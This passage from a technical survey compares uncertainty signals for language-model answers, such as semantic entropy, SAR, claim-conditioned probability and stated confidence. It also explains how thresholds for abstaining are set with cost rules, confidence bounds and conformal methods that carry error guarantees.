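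Using ten samples also made a bigger difference on AmbigQA. With three samples, repetition had an AUROC of 0.769 and a coverage of 16.7%, slightly below the 17.4% coverage for probability. With five, coverage rose to 24.3%.

### Short answers, long answers and translations

The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues covers more signals and more kinds of output. They ran the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on four question sets, news summarization and translation into English. The score is again the prediction–rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

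*Average disagreement* and *SAR* (Shifting Attention to Relevance) did especially well. Average disagreement, which the benchmark calls the degree matrix, is the disagreement $A$ from Hamidieh and colleagues' study, computed with similarities from an entailment model. SAR pools the probabilities of similar samples without grouping them, and gives less weight to words that matter little to the meaning.

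In each table cell, the first figure is for Stable LM and the second is for Mistral. *AlignScore* is a model trained to judge whether two texts agree on the facts.

| Task and quality measure | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Average disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.41 |
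| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| News summaries, AlignScore | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German to English, COMET | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.41, 0.34 |
| German to English, AlignScore | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.31, 0.29 |

For multiple-choice questions, the answer's probability is clearly the best of the four signals. For short free-text answers, average disagreement outperforms it by 0.04 to 0.07, a gain that may not justify the extra samples. For summaries, the answer's probability is nearly useless, and the sampling methods work moderately well.

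No signal in the benchmark was consistently best on mathematics. A hybrid of probability and Mahalanobis distance came first for Stable LM, with a score of 0.50. Claim-conditioned probability, which the next subsection explains, came first for Mistral, with 0.53.

For translations, the best signal depends on the quality metric. With COMET, the answer's probability does better than average disagreement by about 0.1 for both models. With AlignScore, average disagreement does better by nearly 0.2, possibly because AlignScore's training data include entailment judgments and average disagreement uses similarities from an entailment model, so the two may share some errors. COMET was trained on people's ratings of translations, so it is probably the more reliable metric here.

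Vashurin and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and grouped the outputs by length, averaging over both models.

| Length in characters | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Average disagreement | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
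| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

The trend supports answer probability for very short outputs and sampling for longer ones, but the pooled figures exaggerate how well sampling works on long text. Average disagreement scored 0.78 on the pooled long text, but no more than 0.41 on mathematics, summaries or translations separately. This is probably because the summaries had average AlignScores of only 0.03 and 0.07, while the translations averaged above 0.8. A signal can therefore score well on the mixture just by telling summaries from translations. The distance from the training data that Ren and colleagues measured had the same advantage on mixed sources.

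### Checking one claim at a time

For a biography, an operator may want to withhold single claims instead of the whole text. Sampling is awkward here, because another sample may not mention the claim at all. *Claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) works from one text. At each token of a claim, it takes the model's most probable alternatives and asks an entailment model how each would change the claim's meaning. It then ignores the alternatives that neither entail nor contradict the original:

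$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}}.$$

CCP multiplies the values for a claim's tokens, and a low product means high uncertainty. Suppose a model wrote "She was born in 1950" after giving "1950" a probability of 0.4, "1951" 0.1 and "Paris" 0.5. "Paris" would give her birthplace without contradicting the year, so CCP excludes it, and the value for "1950" is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The score leaves out the model's uncertainty about what to mention next.

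Vashurin and colleagues tested CCP on claims from biographies of 100 people per language, with GPT-4 labelling the claims. For Mistral's English biographies, the AUROC was 0.74 for CCP, 0.65 for the claim's plain probability and 0.62 for P(True). CCP also had the highest AUROC in Arabic (0.73) and Russian (0.67), and tied with P(True) in Chinese at 0.61. GPT-4's labels matched human ones for 98% of a sample of English claims and 89% in each of the other languages.

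### Text-only signals on newer models

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only text, using four models from 2025. It used 500 questions per dataset and five samples at temperature 1. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the free-text answers against references.

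The table gives AUROCs averaged over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA. In the "candidates" rows, the model lists several possible answers and divides a probability of 1 among them and "none of the above". *Support from samples* uses an entailment model to measure how much the other samples support the answer.

| Signal | Replies | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
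| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Candidates with probabilities | 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Support from samples | 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Asking for competing candidate answers made stated confidence a better signal for every model. With GPT-5-mini, stated confidence from one such reply ranked answers ten points better than semantic entropy from five samples. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model varies its wording more, which may make methods that compare samples less reliable. Combining samples with stated probabilities did best overall, except that SteerConf had a slightly higher average (both round to 0.83). SteerConf asks each question with several prompts that urge different levels of caution, then multiplies the average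 stated confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answers are.

Stated confidence has a larger advantage when the question lists the possible answers. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, asking the model to give its two best options and a confidence for each in one reply had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. Vashurin and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU, the best form of stated confidence scored 0.44 and the best sampling method scored 0.32, while on TriviaQA sampling scored higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.55.

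This success doesn't extend to every task. *MADE* (2026), which had models assign several labels to each report of a faulty medical device, found that stated confidence did poorly for both generative models tested. Agreement among samples trailed token entropy by 0.03. "Thinking" models failed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates in that set-up, and models fine-tuned for the task were the most reliable. There is still little side-by-side evidence on models with long hidden reasoning, so the rankings above may not hold for them.

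### When the grading favours one signal

The ranking of signals can change when a signal and the grading share a bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, using eight signals, four question sets and four open models. They graded the same answers with seven different rules for marking them right or wrong, and the ranking changed with the rule.

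Random marking errors would not do this. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the signal, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74, and 0.70 appears as 0.66. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the signals keep the same order as long as $a + b$ exceeds 1.

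Answer length breaks this independence, because the plain probability of an answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer, and word-overlap rules also tend to give long answers lower scores. The usual overlap score (F1) is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference that the answer contains, so it is low if either share is low. If the reference is the single word "Canberra", a right answer of $n$ words that contains it once scores $2/(n+1)$. With the threshold of 0.3 that Kuhn and colleagues used, such an answer counts as wrong if it has six or more words.

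The next table applies this rule to eight invented answers to such questions. The wrong answers share no words with their reference answers. Signal L uses only length and scores shorter answers as more confident. Signal Q ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

| Words | Truth | Overlap | Marked | Score from Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | right | 0.29 | wrong | 0.95 |
| 1 | right | 1.00 | right | 0.90 |
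| 9 | right | 0.20 | wrong | 0.85 |
| 3 | right | 0.50 | right | 0.80 |
| 1 | wrong | 0 | wrong | 0.40 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | wrong | 0.30 |
| 6 | wrong | 0 | wrong | 0.20 |
| 9 | wrong | 0 | wrong | 0.10 |

The right and wrong answers have the same lengths, so the true AUROC of L is 0.5. The true AUROC of Q is 1. However, the rule marks two answers right and six wrong, which gives 12 pairs to compare. Counting ties as half, L orders 10 of these pairs correctly by the rule's labels, for an AUROC of 0.83, and Q orders 9, for an AUROC of 0.75. The rule's labeling errors therefore place L above Q.

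Real results show the same effect in a milder form. Santilli and colleagues tested answer length itself as a signal. It was competitive when they graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when another language model did the grading. They had asked for full-sentence answers, where the bias is stronger. Kuhn and colleagues' rule agreed well with hand grading because OPT's answers were mostly short.

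To find out which rules to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. A prompted language model and AlignScore matched their grades best. Some other rules showed no agreement with the human grades because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also varied with the question set and with how wordy the answers were.

Using a language model as the grader can bias the results. If the same model supplies the signal and the grades, the errors in both may coincide. Stated confidence might also share a bias with the grader through vocabulary or style. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, GPT-5.1 graded answers from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family. The reference answers should limit any bias towards a related model, but ruling it out would require a sample of human grades.

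### Metrics, tuning and changed answers

Even with perfect grading, the best signal could depend on the metric. In Cole and colleagues' test of Flan-PaLM on clear questions, answer probability had the best AUROC (0.833), but diversity had the highest coverage at 80% accuracy (74.7%, compared with 70.7% for probability). AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, including answers that a system would never release. Coverage at 80% accuracy depends only on how many errors rank above one cut-off. An operator who already knows the error limit should compare signals at that limit. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) instead evaluates a range of operating points, which suits a comparison meant for many uses.

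Sampling settings also affect the results. Cole and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues had found best for entropy on OPT, while Wang and Zhang used 1. Neither group tuned the temperature separately for each signal, so a signal may score lower because the shared temperature suits it badly. Five samples may also be too few to show how well sampling methods can perform. On Qwen3-4B, Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples, while averages of stated confidence fluctuated.

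Small test sets make AUROC estimates noisy. GPT-5-mini got only about 25 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong, which gives an AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.05. On this set, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73 when the candidate probabilities were averaged over samples, but that drop could be due to chance.

Some methods change the answer as well as the score. T3, a method in Wang and Zhang's test, has the model explain every option of a multiple-choice question and then compare the explanations. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.87, the same as for candidate probabilities averaged over samples. But T3 answered only 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.4% for the averaged probabilities. AUROC doesn't measure this difference in accuracy. On the same questions, SteerConf raised accuracy from 75.7% to 79.6%, averaged over the four models, but its AUROC was only 0.77.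 A fair test of signals keeps the answers fixed, while whole systems should be compared by their risk at equal coverage.

### Does rank-calibration help?

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids some of these problems. A signal is *rank-calibrated* if lower uncertainty always goes with higher average quality. Let $U$ be the uncertainty of a random answer, and $\text{reg}(u)$ the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. For every $u$, the share of answers that are at least as certain should equal the share at levels with at least as high an average quality. The *rank-calibration error* is the average gap between the two shares:

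$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Big|\,P_{U'}\big(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)\big) - P_{U'}\big(U' \le U\big)\Big|,$$

where $U'$ is the uncertainty of a second random answer.

Suppose a signal sorts answers into three equal groups of low, medium and high uncertainty, with average quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. For each group in turn, the share of answers in groups that are at least as certain is 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The share in groups with at least as high an average quality is 1/3, 1 and 2/3, because the medium-uncertainty group has lower quality than the high-uncertainty group. The gaps between the two shares are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, and the error is their average, 0.22.

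The measure works with graded quality, so nobody has to choose a threshold for "right". It also allows an entropy to be compared with a probability, even though entropy has no fixed upper limit. But it doesn't remove a length bias, since $\text{reg}(u)$ comes from the same grading rule. It also doesn't capture how much quality differs between groups. Average qualities of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give an error of zero, just as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 do, although abstaining would barely help in the first case. An operator therefore still needs a risk-coverage curve.

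### Choosing with limited access and budget

When only the model's text is available and it gives one reply per question, the best-supported method is to ask for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging these probabilities over five replies improves the ranking further. For questions with listed options, stated probabilities are also worth trying before agreement among samples.

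When token probabilities are available, one greedy answer is enough for most short factual questions and for questions answered with an option letter. Ten samples are worth the extra compute when questions are ambiguous. For summaries, sampling with an entailment model works better. For translations, SAR did about as well as the output's probability when COMET was used to measure quality, so the output's probability is a reasonable default because it takes less compute. For long factual texts, CCP can flag individual claims without further samples from the model.

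Someone who runs the model and has graded answers can also train a probe, which adds almost no computation per question. None of these comparisons includes both probes and the best text-only methods on newer models, and the earlier results suggest that probes can fail on questions unlike those they were trained on.

Operators learn more from testing the signals they can run on their own questions than from a published ranking. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. A test of that size can separate a signal at 0.70 from one at 0.80, but not one at 0.78 from one at 0.80. When two signals are that close, the one that needs less compute is the sensible choice.

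## How does a score become a rule for answering, and what can be guaranteed?

A score only ranks answers, so someone still has to choose a threshold for answering. If the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is relative to an abstention. Otherwise, the operator has to find a threshold by testing on held-out labelled questions.

### Thresholds from costs

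Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$p - k(1-p), \quad\text{which is positive when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, $k = 3$ and the system should answer only when $p$ is above 0.75. If abstaining earns $g$ points, perhaps because a person then answers the question, the threshold rises to $(k+g)/(1+k)$.

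This rule works only if $p$ is accurate. Terven and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-14B with 2,000 TriviaQA questions, using rewards that make $\tau$ the best threshold and setting $\tau$ to 0.65 and 0.85. With raw P(True) as the probability, the system released 71.0% of its answers, and 35.7% of those were wrong, so it scored worse than if it had never answered. Rescaling P(True) brought the score just above zero. At $\tau = 0.85$, however, the system released only two of the 2,000 answers with rescaled P(True), compared with 20.9% with a judge they trained separately.

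If the probabilities are right, a threshold of $\tau$ should keep the error rate among released answers below $1-\tau$. The table shows whether the judge met that limit. The judge's rescaling used only data from TriviaQA.

| Test questions | $\tau$ | Error limit | Answers released | Released answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 35% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 15% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
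| Natural Questions | 0.65 | 35% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 | 15% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

On Natural Questions, the judge still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities were too high for the cost rule to work. An operator who uses the cost rule has to recheck the judge's calibration for each new kind of question.

### Telling the model the costs

It takes less work to state the rewards and penalties in the prompt and let the model decide. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would receive +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Their prompt also asked for a stated confidence and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. By the formula above, a model that followed these values would answer when its probability of being right exceeded 0.7. After each abstention,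 the researchers asked for a best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 56% and its error rate from 53% to 36%, still above the 30% that a working threshold of 0.7 would allow. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%. The prompt did better than this method with Llama 3 8B (an error rate of 52% compared with 57%) and about equally well with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

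The researchers then tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles. The fourth column shows the threshold implied by each set of payoffs, and the last shows the share of its correct answers that the model gave without being pressed to guess.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Released answers wrong | Right answers released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
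| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large changed almost nothing. A large reward for abstaining had an effect, but the model kept answering even when "I don't know" was worth more than a correct answer. Payoffs in a prompt can therefore shift how often a model answers, but an operator can't calculate the result in advance and has to measure it.

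### Why the observed error rate is not enough

The harm from a wrong answer or an abstention is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to put a number on either the interruption or a mistake. They instead let the user choose a target error rate, and look for a threshold that meets it on labelled examples.

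The error rate on those examples can be misleadingly low. In the ten-answer example near the start, a threshold of 0.65 released five answers, one of them wrong, for an observed risk of 20%. A system that is wrong half the time would make at most one error in five answers about 19% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the true risk is low.

A confidence bound takes luck into account. Suppose the operator fixes the threshold in advance, and the system then releases $n$ held-out answers with $e$ errors. The bound is the error rate $b$ at which a record this good or better would occur with probability only $\delta$:

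$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, the true risk is no higher than $b$. For one error in five and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is 66%. If there are no errors, only the first term remains, so $(1-b)^n = \delta$ and

$$b = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

At $n = 58$ this gives 5.03%, and at $n = 59$ it gives 4.95%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% therefore needs 59 released answers with no errors. With one error the operator needs 93, and with two, 124. If the system answers half of its questions, it needs about twice as many held-out questions to release that many answers.

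This calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound. A simpler alternative, the Hoeffding bound, adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. It is much looser when errors are rare. With 59 answers and no errors, it gives a bound of 15.9%, and getting below 5% takes 600 answers without an error.

### Paying for the search

Testing 20 thresholds and keeping one that passes raises the chance of accepting a bad threshold by luck. If all 20 were bad and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The tests use the same questions, so they aren't independent and the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The usual correction is to run each of $K$ tests at level $\delta/K$, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below $\delta$.

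Geifman and El-Yaniv keep $K$ small with a binary search. Their procedure sorts the $m$ labelled examples by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold to release more answers; otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each test halves the remaining range, so the search takes $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ tests. With 1,000 examples, it runs ten tests, each at $\delta = 0.005$, which raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 104. Testing all 1,000 thresholds would raise it to 194.

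The experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used about 5,000 labelled examples and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. For a target error of 2%, the system answered 84.7% of the test photographs and got 1.5% of those wrong. The search returns its last threshold even if it failed the test, so an operator has to check the reported bound.

For language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses a list of $K$ thresholds fixed in advance. The method computes the bound at $\delta/K$ for each threshold and, among those that pass, chooses the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, it reports that the target is unattainable. The theorem requires the held-out and future questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are drawn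 at random from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of held-out questions, the method then returns either no threshold or one whose true risk meets the target.

The theorem holds for any score, but with a poor score, a threshold passes only if the model answers few questions. Dong and Shinnou tested semantic entropy from ten samples on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. The table gives results with the Clopper–Pearson bound, with coverage averaged over the splits in which a threshold passed.

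| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 0 | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 0 | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.9% | 17.6% | 34 | 62.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 86 | 13.2% |

Llama made more errors than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen but could answer more than twice as many questions at the 5% target, so its most confident answers must have been more reliable.

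The theorem doesn't cover these results, though, because the experiments used $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$. Dong and Shinnou justify this by *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues past failures, testing every observed score and keeping the last one that passes. In the 14 splits where Vicuna 13B passed at the 5% target, its average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%. Even a valid guarantee limits only how often the procedure goes wrong across all runs, not how often it goes wrong among the runs that pass, which are more likely to have passed by luck when few runs pass.

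### A rule that looks safe and isn't

A weaker guarantee is that the target is met on average over all the held-out samples an operator might have drawn. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that even this guarantee can fail if the threshold is chosen too freely. They examined an earlier rule that keeps a running total as the threshold loosens. For a target $\alpha$, the total falls by $\alpha$ for each right answer released and rises by $1-\alpha$ for each wrong one. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower.

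At a target of 20%, each right answer subtracts 0.2 from the total and each error adds 0.8, so the total can rise above the limit and later fall below it again. The loosest passing threshold may pass only because of one of these chance drops. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with 25 held-out answers in which the true risk under this rule is 20.8%. They calculated this figure exactly, so it isn't due to sampling noise.

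Their correction first certifies a cautious threshold on separate labelled data, then lets the search loosen it by only a limited number of observed scores. The search is shorter when the cautious threshold has less margin below the target. The table compares the two rules at a 20% target.

| Model and questions | Coverage, earlier rule | Error rate, earlier rule | Coverage, corrected | Error rate, corrected |
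| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B, CommonsenseQA | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TriviaQA | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

The corrected rule is far more cautious than necessary here. In the first row, the model meets the target without withholding any answers. Starting from the loosest certified threshold, instead of the one with the largest margin, raised coverage there to 99.97%. *Learn then Test*, an existing method that tests each candidate threshold statistically, had higher coverage than the corrected rule in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also stronger, because with high probability it controls the risk of the particular threshold chosen. The counterexample is therefore more useful to operators than the new method.

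### Conformal selection, step by step

*Conformal* methods compare a new case with labelled ones by rank, so they need no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, use one to decide which machine-written labels to keep and which to pass to people, a stronger model or nobody. It works on a batch of $m$ new items:

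1. Grade the model's labels on $n$ held-out items and set aside the $n_0$ wrong ones.
2. For each new label, count the known errors that have a lower uncertainty score. Its *p-value* is this count plus 1, divided by $n_0 + 1$. (The published version replaces the 1 with a random number between 0 and 1, and also breaks ties at random.)
3. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest and find the largest $j$ for which
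$$p_{(j)} \le \alpha\,\frac{j}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}.$$
4. Keep the $j$ labels with the lowest p-values.

If a new label is wrong, it is equally likely to take any rank among the known errors, so the chance that its p-value is at most $t$ is no more than $t$. Suppose 99 held-out labels include 19 errors. The estimated error rate is then $(19+1)/(99+1)$, or 20%, so about 20 of 100 new labels should be wrong. About 30% of those 20, or six, should have p-values of at most 0.3. If 60 of the new labels have p-values in that range, about six of the 60, or 10%, are wrong. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $j = 60$, the limit in step 3 is 0.3, so the method keeps these 60.

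If the held-out and new items are independent draws from the same source, the expected share of errors among the kept labels is at most the target $\alpha$. This expectation is an average over random draws of both the held-out items and the batch, so the share of errors in a particular batch can exceed $\alpha$. The next table compares this method with Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search at a 10% target, with 1,000 graded items. MedMCQA is a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

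| Model and questions | All labels wrong | Kept, binary search | Wrong, binary search | Kept, conformal | Wrong, conformal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 18.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% | 80.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, MedMCQA | 33.4% | 15.7% | 4.6% | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 40.4% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 21.1% | 9.9% |

The conformal method keeps more labels partly because its guarantee is weaker. The binary search had to find a threshold whose own risk met the target with 80% confidence. The conformal method only has to meet the target on average across draws of the calibration data, so low risk on some draws can offset high risk on others.

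The quality of the signal also affects how many answers a model can keep. On 500 competition mathematics problems with a target error rate of 5%, a DeepSeek model with an error rate of 6.2% kept only 48% of its answers on average. A perfect ranking of those answers would have met the target by withholding 1.3% of them. A small Qwen3 model with a slightly higher error rate, 6.6%, kept 93% under the same method.

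### Prediction sets for clinical questions

Other conformal methods return a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, computed such sets for questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical cases. In the simpler of their two versions, each held-out question gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The method takes the 90th percentile of these scores, $\hat q$, and for a new question keeps every option whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

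For exchangeable questions, the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. A strict guarantee of at least 90% needs a slightly higher percentile. A system could answer when only one option remains and abstain otherwise, but the 90% rate might not hold for the answers it gave. If 60 of 100 questions have one-option sets, and all ten sets that lack the right option are among them, only 50 of the 60 answers (83%) are right.

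Machcha and colleagues instead used the size of the set as a measure of uncertainty. Adding an explicit option to abstain generally enlarged the sets more than deleting essential facts from the question did. Part of this increase may have occurred simply because there was one more option to include.

The models rarely abstained when they should have. Human annotators thought abstaining was right for 77.6% of a sample of questions with missing facts, but the model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where they thought it should. Of its abstentions, 71.4% were appropriate. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. Abstaining at random would have been appropriate slightly more often, 77.6% of the time, but seven abstentions are too few to establish a difference.

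### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified risk of 5% means that, over many questions like the held-out ones, at most 5% of the released answers will be wrong. It doesn't mean that each answer has a 95% chance of being right, because some may be nearly certain and others close to guesses.

Terven and colleagues also point out that some conformal methods for abstention control a different quantity, the chance that a question gets a wrong answer. A system that answers 10% of its questions and gets half of those wrong gives wrong answers to only 5% of all questions, but its selective risk, which is what matters to a user reading one of its answers, is 50%.

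An average error rate can also hide a group of questions on which the system does badly. Suppose 80% of the released answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are to hard ones, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 10%. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, the overall rate rises to 17.5%, although the system is no worse at either kind. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found that, with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after such a shift.

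They therefore set a threshold for each group in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups, such as hard questions in one subject, at the bottom. They first compare a question's score with the threshold of its narrowest group, and move up the tree if it doesn't pass. Each broader group's threshold is set using only the questions that the narrower groups didn't answer, since those tend to be harder. They divide the allowed failure probability among the groups, which makes every test stricter. To certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence, a single group needs 29 answers without an error, while with five groups, each needs 44.

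On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method had no violations in 500 trials with Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen abstained from every question, while Llama still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. The method protects only the groups that the operator defines, and it doesn't protect against kinds of questions missing from the held-out data.

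### Moving a threshold or retraining the model

A threshold can be changed in seconds, while a model trained to abstain answers at a fixed rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested what training offers in return for that loss of control. Its main comparison was with TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

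At the same coverage, a trained model can have a lower error rate because it answers better or because it chooses better which questions to decline. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those declined by a semantic entropy threshold on the original model. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from its answers. It corrected more of the original model's mistakes than it introduced, which lowered the error rate by about five percentage points.

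The researchers therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied a threshold to the output of a probe on the hidden states. The table gives error rates among released answers, averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set. The error rates in each row are measured at the coverage of the abstention-trained model. R-Tuning and UCPO are other methods of training a model to abstain.

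| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The small lead over TruthRL comes from one model. The new method's error rate was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3 8B and 0.3 points higher on the other two models, on average across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. The new method has a clearer advantage in control over coverage. Retraining TruthRL with rewards for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings.

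This training method may be part of the reason. The algorithm samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. Terven and colleagues note that if every reply is an answer, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparisons don't change. The model learns about the penalty only from questions that it answers in some replies and abstains from in others.

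In their own comparison, the best of the four trained variants answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The separate judge answered more questions and got a smaller share of them wrong. Training the judge took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours, though it used about four times as many questions.

A separate threshold still needs new tests whenever the model changes, because a guarantee based on the old model's scores does not apply to the new model. Training Llama for accuracy often weakened its own uncertainty signals, including semantic entropy and P(True), while a probe refitted to the new model held up much better.
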